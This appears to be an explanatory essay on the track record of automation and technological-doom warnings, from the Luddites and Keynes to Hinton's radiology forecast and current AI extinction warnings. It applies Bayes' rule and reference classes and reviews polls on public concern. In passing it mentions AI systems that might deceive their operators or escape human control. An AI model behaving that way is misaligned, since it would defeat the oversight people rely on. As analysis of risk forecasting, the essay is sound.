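Hinton's prediction about performance was more accurate, though he expected the change too soon and was right about only part of the work. Gans noted in 2025 that most AI models for radiology look for a single condition in a single type of image. In 2026, Knowable Magazine described AI as matching or exceeding the performance of human physicians. Both can be true, because a program may beat a doctor at finding a lung nodule and still be unable to identify whatever is wrong in an unlabelled scan. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis and, according to The Decoder, that he overestimated how fast the field would move. A forum discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*,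 dates the end of his ten-year window to November 2026, which has now passed.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading images takes only about a third of their time. They also oversee examinations, advise other doctors and teach. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped make scans quicker and cheaper, so doctors order more of them. Between 2018 and early 2025, radiologists' caseloads rose 25 per cent.

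Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. He argues that if AI has not displaced workers in a job that seemed so exposed, other workers should feel safer. His argument holds only for jobs with similar protection. No law requires a licensed professional to check a marketing email or a customer-service reply, and demand for these may not grow as fast as demand for scans.

### How the warnings score

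| Warning | Date given | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | None | Right about their own trades; no forecast for the whole economy |
| Keynes, 1930 | 2030 | Right about income so far, probably wrong about leisure |
| Labour experts in Time, 1961 | None | Overtaken by growth and policy; partly right about the unskilled |
| Kennedy, 1962 | The 1960s | Right, with his condition included |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | Already under way | Wrong about employment |
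| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | None firm | Not a forecast of job losses; early about trucks |
| Hinton, 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Early and partly right about diagnosis, wrong about training |

These scores depend on which wording scorers use and how they interpret it. They will mark Keynes wrong if they use the shortened quotation, and Hinton wrong if they read his advice as a forecast that the profession would disappear.

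The business cycle also makes automation warnings look worse than they are. The American Interest points out that gloom about automation in the 1950s and 1960s grew in downturns and faded in recoveries. Keynes wrote during a slump, Time during a recession, and Frey and Osborne when unemployment was still high after the financial crisis. Unemployment usually falls after a recession, regardless of automation. A warning issued when unemployment is near its peak will therefore seem to have failed a few years later, even if machines are slowly taking over some kinds of work. But the pattern also counts against the people who issued the warnings, because they tended to mistake a slump for a permanent change.

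### What the national totals hide

The strong case for optimism rests on total employment. In two centuries of mechanisation, no industrial country has seen technology push unemployment steadily upwards. Mokyr and his colleagues explain that many forecasts of mass unemployment failed because forecasters looked at inventions that produce existing goods with less labour and overlooked inventions that create new goods and the jobs needed to make and sell them. Forecasters can easily count the people a machine will replace, but nobody in 1964 could have listed the jobs that personal computers would create.

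The gains often went to different people, in different places, from those who lost their jobs. Bowen's introduction to the commission's report notes that coal mining employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954 and calls Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope". Machines such as the cotton picker pushed many black farm workers into the cities, where less skilled factory jobs were disappearing. In early 1966, unemployment was near 4 per cent, but factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

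The commission considered this serious enough to recommend public jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum family income and permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas. Reuther and four other members still complained that the report lacked urgency. Conversable Economist, which uses the commission's findings to calm present-day fears about technology, concedes that its recommendations sound "fairly extreme" by modern standards. The country accepted the commission's diagnosis but largely ignored those recommendations.

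The heaviest losses came after the argument about automation had ended. The American Interest dates them from the recession of 1973–74. Akst cites estimates that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. For men who had not finished high school, they fell by 66 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the share of men outside the labour force tripled to 18 per cent. Between 1990 and 2010, the United States lost 6.3 million manufacturing jobs, more than a third of the total.

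Automation caused only part of this. Foreign competition closed many factories, more women and immigrants were competing for work, and some of the men outside the labour force had retired early. Economists disagree about how much each factor contributed. But the people who did worst were those some earlier writers had worried about. In 1956, Daniel Bell called visions of a jobless nation "silly", but in the same work he predicted that many older workers might never find suitable jobs again and that pockets of the country would become "depressed areas". His main mistake was expecting those pockets to be small.

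An unemployment rate can fail to reflect such losses because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town have jobs and the mine lays off 100 of them. If 60 give up looking and 40 keep trying, the labour force shrinks to 940 and the unemployment rate is 40/940, or 4.3 per cent. That rate would look healthy even though one in ten workers has lost a job. The loss has an even smaller effect on national statistics, where hiring at a new office park in another state can offset it.

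Optimists in the 1960s had a similar problem when they pointed out that non-farm employment had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963. A writer in Commentary replied that government hiring accounted for 46 per cent of that growth, government contracts for 19 per cent, non-profit institutions for 16 per cent and part-time private jobs for 14 per cent. That leaves about 5 per cent for full-time jobs created by private demand. The reply was fair about the sources of growth, but public jobs still count as employment, and private hiring soon recovered.

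### How the warnings are remembered

Much of what people now know about these warnings comes from lists, most of them compiled to support an argument. One example is *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation. The piece presents alarming quotations as if they were new, then reveals that they date from 1927 to 1984. The technique is effective, and the piece goes on to argue against a universal basic income and a tax on robots.

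It quotes Kennedy on the "major domestic challenge" but not on the economy's ability to absorb displaced workers. It also describes the Triple Revolution committee as a group of business leaders, although its members were mostly left-wing intellectuals and activists. That mistake matters because executives predicting the end of work would have been speaking against their own interests and from direct knowledge of their factories. The committee's members wanted a guaranteed income and believed that automation made it necessary.

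Other compilers have looser aims. Beck, in The Washington Times, cites the Luddites, Keynes, Kennedy and the 1964 letter to reassure workers about AI. Pessimists Archive lists the fears by decade and includes people who disagreed at the time, such as President Eisenhower, who called them groundless in 1955. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI lists Hinton's forecast with a "predicted arrival" of 2021 and omits his remark that it might take ten years. Fortune's headline wrongly reports him as saying that radiologists "were obsolete".

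None of these writers had to invent anything, because editors like a short, frightening sentence and cut the dull one after it, and the next writer copies the short version. Sympathetic writers use the short version too. Frey and Osborne wanted Keynes as a forerunner, so the alarming half of his thought was as useful to them as it was to their critics.

The lists also leave out warnings that came true. They rarely mention Bell's depressed areas or the West Virginia miners whom Kennedy had met. Because the compilers were looking for failures, the share of failures on a list doesn't measure how often automation warnings fail. To measure that, someone would have to collect forecasts from a given period, including local and modest ones, before knowing how they turned out, and then score them all.

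### White-collar jobs in 2026

Dario Amodei has made the most prominent automation warning whose date has not yet passed. He said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which means by 2030, and linked this to unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. If he has changed his mind, the newer view deserves to be checked against outcomes too, but the record so far suggests that people will remember the original warning.

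His warning differs from those of 1930 and 1961 because he gave it when unemployment was low, so he can't have mistaken a recession for a permanent change, and a recovery can't make him look wrong. One of his two claims could also prove right and the other wrong. Half of the entry-level posts could disappear without unemployment getting anywhere near 10 per cent, because young graduates who fail to find office work may take other jobs or stay in education.

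The claim about unemployment has little support so far, since Messer's figures show the US unemployment rate staying below 5 per cent through the first three quarters of 2026. That rate is a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs, because a graduate who wanted an office job but took one in a shop counts as employed.

The economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about radiologists, expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI becomes able to do every task in a job. He points out that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants. The software took over the routine sums, and accountants moved into more complex advisory work.

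In 1961 a congressman told Time that the real problem with automation was "the worker who is not hired". That fear faded when the economy recovered. Jobs lost this way are hard to see at the time, because companies announce layoffs but not the posts they leave empty.

It is unclear how much AI has contributed to recent white-collar job losses. Companies including Snap and Block have cited AI when laying off thousands of people. But many technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply, so some of the cuts would probably have happened without AI. Executives also have a reason to blame AI rather than admit that they overhired.

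Economists could better judge whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring by comparing similar companies that adopted it at different times. If hiring falls soon after a company adopts AI, and falls most for tasks that AI does well, AI becomes a much more likely cause. If hiring falls equally in companies that barely use AI, interest rates or earlier overhiring are more likely causes.

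## Whether failed automation warnings are evidence against AI risk

Forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record, although some narrower forecasts about particular trades came true. A mistake about jobs in 1964 is not obviously evidence about what an AI system might do in 2036, so critics who use that record against warnings of AI catastrophe need to connect the two. They usually do this by treating both as examples of alarm about new technology.

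### The case for starting from a low probability

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. In *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), the columnist George Pitcher calls the present mood "eschatological hysteria and Luddism", a combination of fear of the end of the world and fear for jobs.

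In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) chooses examples that are harder to dismiss. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* supported similar fears with a computer model called World3. Recht thinks that charts and simulations gave these forecasts an "illusory objectivity", and that they do the same for AI forecasts. *The Limits to Growth* is a doubtful example of failure, since it projected that growth would reach its limits within a century of 1972. But Ehrlich was a trained biologist, and the famines of the 1970s were far smaller than he predicted.

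Cases like Ehrlich's make the critics' argument much stronger than a list of silly panics would. If failed alarms often came with arguments that clever people found convincing, a convincing argument is weak evidence that the next alarm is real. Most people cannot check the technical case for AI catastrophe, so they have good reason to start from how often such alarms have been right.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 new technologies cause a catastrophe, and that serious people warn about all 10. They also warn about 30 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, which makes 297 false alarms. A technology that draws a warning then has a 10 in 307 chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 3 per cent. That is still low, but about three times the 1 per cent rate for all new technologies.

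If serious people warn about only 2 per cent of harmless technologies, there are about 20 false alarms, and the chance that a warning is correct rises to 10 in 30. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often people warn about harmless technologies. A list of failed warnings can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the harmless technologies that nobody warned about.

### How much a failed warning should cost the warner

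A failed warning is also evidence about the person who gave it. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is a way to work out how much. It uses odds, so that a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a forecaster has issued 20 unrelated warnings, giving each event a 5 per cent chance, and none of the events has happened. Either her figures are right, or she exaggerates and the true chance was 0.5 per cent each time. The chance that none of the 20 would happen is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, if she is right, and 0.995²⁰, or 90 per cent, if she exaggerates. The first is about 0.4 times the second, so someone who began with even odds that she was right should now put the chance at about 28 per cent.

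That loss of credibility is real but modest for 20 failures in a row. The same 20 outcomes give little evidence about whether the true rate is 5 per cent or 4 per cent. Warners lose far more credibility when confident warnings fail. The table compares each kind of warner with an alternative in which the true chance was always 0.5 per cent.

| Warnings followed by nothing | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the warner is right, starting at 50% |
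|---|---|---|
| One at 5% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Twenty at 5% | 0.40 | 28% |
| One at 50% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Five at 50% | 0.03 | 3% |
| One at 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

One failed warning at 90 per cent damages a warner's credibility as much as about 50 failed warnings at 5 per cent. If one of her 5 per cent warnings comes true, the odds that she is credible rise tenfold (5 ÷ 0.5), which offsets about 50 failures. If 5 per cent is the correct probability, she will average only 19 failures per success, so an audience that followed Bayes' rule would not lose faith in her over the long run.

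Mueller makes the point about confidence without the mathematics. He observes that Hans Morgenthau, who thought nothing could prevent a nuclear war, lost credibility over the years. He also cites other equally confident predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything called life was close and unavoidable, and the ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world. By the rule, these men should have lost nearly all their credibility as forecasters of war, though the prime minister was right that another terrible war would come.

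Mueller finds today's AI alarmists "more cagey", and one safe decade is indeed only weak evidence against a warning of a 10 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. He expects that few people will notice when the ten years are up. A low probability makes a warning harder to discredit, but it also justifies fewer precautions. Several safe decades would begin to count against such warnings, if anyone was still tracking them.

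Each warning that did not come true would count once, however many people had given it. If a hundred researchers each put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 per cent and humanity survives, a critic who counts a hundred failures has counted the same outcome a hundred times.

A warning without a date is harder to test. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without saying when. Without a deadline, a critic can never apply Bayes' rule to that estimate. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody has derived them from a record of past cases, but the same is true of a sceptic's figure of 1 per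 cent.

### Dangers that grow

Under Bayes' rule, failed warnings count more against later ones if the danger was the same each time than if it was growing. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes this argument with the example of a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an untested drug. The doctor says it may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and feels fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

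Alexander also applies Bayes' rule to the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that sending each new type of Western weapon might provoke Russia into a nuclear strike. He compares a theory in which each delivery has a 2 per cent chance of provoking one with a theory in which the chance is zero. After three deliveries and no nuclear strike, someone who began with even odds should still give the first theory a probability of 48.5 per cent.

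Alexander thinks AI resembles the drug. When California considered a bill to require safety testing of very large AI models, opponents said people had also worried about smaller models, which proved safe. He replies that more powerful models are more dangerous, so it makes sense to check again at each size. Lawmakers can also require tests above a certain size without predicting that models of that size will kill anyone.

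Alexander accepts that this defence doesn't cover someone who announces before every election that one party will abolish democracy, because nothing makes that more likely with each election. If she puts the chance at 90 per cent and three elections pass safely, people should return to roughly what they believed before they heard her.

Sceptics answer that the drug example assumes what is in dispute. Every drug is lethal at a high enough dose, but they doubt that AI becomes deadly at any level of capability. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. That is plausible, but being able to help terrorists is far short of being able to exterminate humanity.

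The example also leaves open when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that one of ten rising doses is lethal, and thinks each is equally likely to be the lethal one. Her belief that any of them is lethal should fall to 82 per cent after five safe doses and to 47 per cent after nine. Yet the chance that the next dose is lethal rises from 9 per cent at the start to 16 per cent after five safe doses and 47 per cent after nine. So the doctor is right that the next dose is the most dangerous so far, even though her theory has become weaker, as the patient says.

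That works only because the doctor said in advance that there were ten doses. People who warn about AI seldom say how capable a safe model would have to be for them to concede that they were wrong. Unless they do, a critic can fairly ask whether any number of safe models would change their minds.

### Which past cases to count

The low starting probability comes from a reference class, and reasonable people can choose different ones. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a simple way to turn a record into an estimate for the next case:

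estimate = (cases that came true + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2).

The counts below are invented, because nobody has made a proper count of any of these classes.

| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology scares | 200 | 10 | 5.4% |
| Forecasts of mass unemployment | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Expert warnings that humanity or civilisation will end | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
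| Warnings of extinction by a technology's own builders | 2 | 0 | 25% |

The class with the fewest cases gives the highest estimate because Laplace's formula starts at 50 per cent when there are no cases, and two cases lower it only to 25 per cent. That figure therefore mostly reflects the starting assumption. A narrow class may resemble AI more closely, but it contains too few cases to be informative. Broadening the class gives a steadier number but adds cases that have little to do with AI.

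The class of all technology scares includes some real dangers. Tobacco killed enormous numbers of people and lead in petrol poisoned children, in both cases after people had worried too little. Forecasts of mass unemployment form a more uniform class, but their failure rate applies only to predictions about unemployment, and the claim that AI will kill people is not one of them.

Mueller's cases belong mostly in the third row. They range from the world wars and the Cold War to American fears about Japan, China and terrorism. These are closer to AI catastrophe than the power loom is, since many of the people he quotes predicted the end of civilisation. But most of these people were forecasting how governments would behave, and an argument that AI systems might escape human control depends on different facts.

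In the last row, the physicists who built the atomic bomb are the obvious earlier case of builders who warned about their own creation. People would disagree about whether their warnings failed. Mueller would point out that nuclear war never came, while others would say that it has come close and still could. With so few cases, the result depends largely on how this one is judged.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) argues that people in the industry are less reliable commentators than outsiders because most of their predictions have been wrong. Herbert Simon's forecast about chess and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists give him some support, since both men expected machines to improve faster than they did. But more recently, outside experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, giving it little chance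 of a gold-medal result at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who reject most of the sceptics' arguments they survey in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say that using the past to predict AI's future "stands on shaky ground". If so, people who warn about AI can't rely on historical examples either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be too sure that something is impossible, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is possible, just as the power loom isn't evidence that superintelligence is harmless.

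A low estimate doesn't make a warning safe to ignore. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, 1.9 per cent, a precaution is worth taking if it costs a hundredth of what it would save in a catastrophe. The critics' argument is a good reason not to expect an AI catastrophe, but a much weaker reason not to take precautions against one.

### One example and many examples

The weakest and most popular form of the critics' argument uses a single case. One version holds that because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, AI will be safe too. Opponents have nicknamed this argument the coffeepocalypse. They reply that other fears came true, and ask how anyone knows that AI is more like coffee than tobacco.

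A critic who searches history for a fear that proved groundless and finds one adds no new information, because everyone already knew that at least one existed. A case drawn at random from all past fears would be slightly better evidence. The coffee example isn't even a clear case of a groundless fear, because some rulers feared that coffee houses would breed sedition, and Parisian cafés did later serve as meeting places for revolutionaries.

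Defenders of the argument fairly reply that the coffee example is meant to remind people of many other false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games, not to prove anything by itself. Some add the rule of thumb that a threat usually doesn't materialize when the people describing it stand to gain from being believed. Such rules help people who don't have time to investigate every claim.

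A rule of thumb in favour of calm is useful only if needless panic is more common, or more harmful, than neglect of real danger. The rival rule of thumb, that people ignore real dangers, has its own examples in tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Choosing between the rules would require counting both kinds of mistake over the same period and weighing the harm from each, which neither side has done.

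### Whether earlier scares were about extinction

The investor Sarah Guo told a conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. If she were right, extinction warnings would be common even for harmless technologies, so another one would be very weak evidence of danger.

No serious writer seems to have argued that trains would wipe out humanity. Some Victorian doctors did speculate that the speed and shaking of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws provided separate carriages for the insane. That fear was foolish and had expert backing, much as critics describe, but it was about harm to individual travellers.

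Fear of electricity was more reasonable. New York's tangled overhead wires killed several people. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in full view of a crowd when he touched a telegraph line that should have carried only a low voltage. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury the wires. Meanwhile, Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his rivals' alternating current as deadly. He was an expert who overstated a risk and had a commercial reason to do so, but he didn't say that alternating current would kill everyone.

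When the Large Hadron Collider provoked fears of the end of the world, including a lawsuit from a man in Hawaii, nearly all the physicists who understood the machine said it was safe, and they could explain why. Governments were similarly confident about the millennium bug by late 1999, because programmers knew how to fix it and largely had. With AI, some of the most prominent researchers are among those warning of danger, and there is no comparable consensus that the danger is imaginary.

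If lay people panic about every new technology but experts rarely predict extinction from a harmless one, the calculation at the start of this section should use the 2 per cent figure, not the 30 per cent one, for an expert warning of extinction.

Critics can answer that this comparison is too narrow. It covers a handful of technologies and leaves out Ehrlich, Morgenthau and the historian Arnold Toynbee, who thought in the late 1940s that great wars were growing steadily worse. All three were experts who predicted disaster on a huge scale, and other experts failed to reassure the public. A fair count of expert alarms would include them, and the share of false alarms would look much higher.

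They can also answer that the experts on AI disagree with one another. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips. The lack of a reassuring consensus shows that the question is open, not that the alarmed experts are right. People who are skilled at building AI systems may also not be skilled at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

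### Warnings that only survivors can count

Nobody would survive to record a correct warning of human extinction, so every such warning we can examine has either failed or is still unresolved. This would be true whether the past century was safe or extremely lucky. People who worry about AI conclude that the failure of all past extinction warnings is not evidence against AI risk.

Astronomers and philosophers have studied the same problem with natural disasters. Milan Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 200 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge asteroid impact in a given period. Intelligent life always develops on the 100 planets that escape, but on only 10 of the 100 that are hit. Of the 110 planets with intelligent life, then, only 10 have traces of an impact.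 Judging by all 110, their inhabitants would put the risk at 9 per cent, when it was really 50. If intelligent life could never develop after an impact, they would put the risk at zero.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because observers exist only in places that have escaped them. But if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. From Earth's relatively late formation, they calculate with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. This limit is somewhat reassuring about natural disasters, but it can't be applied to a machine that people are building for the first time.

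Critics' most important answer to the argument from survival is that it applies only to warnings of extinction. Plenty of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines, mass unemployment or even most nuclear wars, and could have recorded that the warnings were right, so the failure of those warnings counts fully as evidence.

Another answer is that survival can be good evidence even for the survivor. Suppose a woman is forced to pull the trigger of a gun aimed at herself ten times. The gun is either empty or fires on half of all pulls. If she lives, she should be almost certain that it was empty, although she could never have observed any other result. All of 1,000 women with empty guns would survive, but only about one of 1,000 women with the other kind would. Someone born in 1940 who has lived through the nuclear age seems to be in the same position. That person existed before the danger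 did, whereas the existence of Ćirković's observers depended on the outcome.

Arguments of this kind depend on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. In the related Doomsday argument, the age of our world so far is a reason to expect that it won't last many times longer. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that this conclusion follows only under certain assumptions, including that there is a single world with one true lifetime and that longer lifetimes start out less probable.

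Even if the argument from survival is completely sound, it shows only that failed extinction warnings cannot be counted as evidence of safety, and it does not provide any new evidence of danger.

### Whether one person's failure counts against another

The argument so far applies Bayes' rule to one warner's own record. Critics of AI warnings usually also count the mistakes of economists, activists and politicians against AI researchers. This is reasonable to the extent that AI researchers share a method with those groups, and a small calculation shows how much a shared method matters.

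Suppose an audience gives each of two forecasters a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. The first makes five predictions, each at 50 per cent, and all five fail, which lowers the audience's estimate that she is reliable to 3 per cent. The estimate for the second should also fall to 3 per cent if he uses the same method, but stay at 50 per cent if his method is unrelated. If the audience thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the methods are the same, its estimate for him should be about 36 per cent (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 50). If it thinks that chance is only 5 per cent, its estimate should be about 48 per cent.

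Automation warnings and AI catastrophe warnings both depend on the claim that machines will soon be able to do most of what people can do. Some automation warnings failed because that claim was wrong or premature. For example, driverless trucks did not arrive when Andrew Yang predicted. Such failures should make people doubt any AI timeline that depends on the same optimism about machines, including one that ends in catastrophe.

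Other automation warnings, such as the Triple Revolution committee's, failed because they were wrong about the economy. That mistake has no bearing on whether an AI system might deceive the people who run it. Most of the famous failures, from the 1930s to the 1960s, were at least partly due to such economic mistakes, so they are weaker evidence against the risk of AI catastrophe than their number suggests.

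A failed automation warning is stronger evidence against an AI risk warning when the same person gave both. Hinton is the clearest example. He was too early about radiology, so a careful listener should expect him to be early again about other AI abilities. In 2023 he predicted AI more intelligent than humans within 5 to 20 years, a range wide enough that nobody can call the prediction wrong before 2043.

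A large group of people giving warnings will also look less reliable than any of its members. If thirty people each name a different year for a catastrophe, at least 29 of them will be wrong, even if the catastrophe comes. A newspaper reader who remembers them all as "the AI people" will see a long run of failures, although no one person failed more than once.

The same test applies to sceptics. Alexander (2026) reviews Pinker's forecasts in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022, the researcher Gary Marcus noticed that OpenAI's language models could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander said that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The next major model, GPT-4, did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem,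 one of the most famous in mathematics.

These failures should lower trust in Pinker's judgement about what AI will be able to do. They bear much less on his other doubts, such as whether a very capable machine would want to kill anyone.

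## How AI warnings have been received, and the effect of suspected motives

Even if past false alarms are weak evidence against AI risk, they may have made the public less willing to believe new warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried AI*, published in the Catholic magazine Crisis, Hendershott (2026) argues that people have heard so many promises of catastrophe that "even sincere warnings sound false". Eight days later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

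### Fear of extinction since 2023

It takes more than one poll to show whether belief has fallen. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, days after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development (YouGov, 2023), and 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

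| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, while companies released one model after another without a catastrophe. A cry-wolf effect could explain the fall, but concern also tends to fade when a frightening subject drops out of the news. According to Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year, an "AI panic" had led to a backlash. The warnings it collects include one from Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who was not sure that humanity would "get out of this decade". The fall in concern didn't last. By June 2025 the figure had risen six points from March, only just more than chance could produce in surveys with a margin of error of about four points.

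By September 2026 concern about AI had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from later that month in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

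Other polls that month also gave high figures. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September, and two days later Landymore (2026) reported similar findings from a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. None of these numbers belongs in the table above. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race. All the September polls also followed a burst of alarming news, so the concern they recorded may fade as it did after 2023.

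Another weakness of polls about concern is that worry is only loosely connected to how likely people think a warning is to be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may worry more than someone who puts it at 10 per cent, because the first is thinking of what would be lost and the second expects it not to happen.

The Pew Research Center has asked a broader question for longer, with steadier results. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By the following August the figure was 52 per cent. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent again in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, and the figure never fell below 50 in between. Concern stayed high through three years of new models without a catastrophe, though many people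 were probably thinking of deepfakes or jobs rather than extinction.

People also seem willing to act. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow development and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. However, these polls are weaker evidence than a record of people taking shelter in a cellar, because telling a pollster that one supports a safety standard takes little effort.

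### Belief in automation warnings

Three pollsters have found the opposite of what should happen if failed warnings weakened belief. Predictions of lost jobs have the longest record of failure, so they should have been the first to lose credibility.

| Pollster | Earlier share expecting fewer jobs | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
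| Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked about the next 20 years, Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten, and Quinnipiac University (2026) used its own wording, so only the direction of change within each row is informative. In Pew's survey, the rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent.

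According to YouGov, the share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 per cent between August 2024 and June 2025. The share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025. The fall may be a cry-wolf effect, in which workers heard warnings about their industry, saw little change and stopped believing them. Or workers may have tried the software and found it less impressive than they feared.

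None of these polls can isolate the effect of past false alarms, because nobody knows how worried people would have been without them. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to read about failed predictions, such as Ehrlich's famines and the Triple Revolution, about warnings that came true, such as those about lead in petrol, or about something unrelated. If those who read about failed predictions then worried less about AI than those who read something unrelated, the difference would be the cry-wolf effect. The polls show only that any such effect has been too weak to outweigh whatever else was making people worry.

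In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that false alarms may have done more harm among researchers than among the public, though they offer no measurements. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that signs of danger have already appeared in small, unimpressive ways in systems that threaten nobody, and that researchers who saw them are now "inoculated against concern".

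One survey is at least compatible with their idea. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared 400 registered US voters with 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The voters rated AI risks as likelier and more damaging than the experts did, and gave existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, a higher probability. The experts may have given lower ratings because they had grown numb or because they knew more. They may also have had reasons to play down risks that their own work could cause, a possibility that Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise.

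### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race looks absurd to anyone who has grasped "the seriousness of the stakes". Two days later Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who felt they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Evan Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent.

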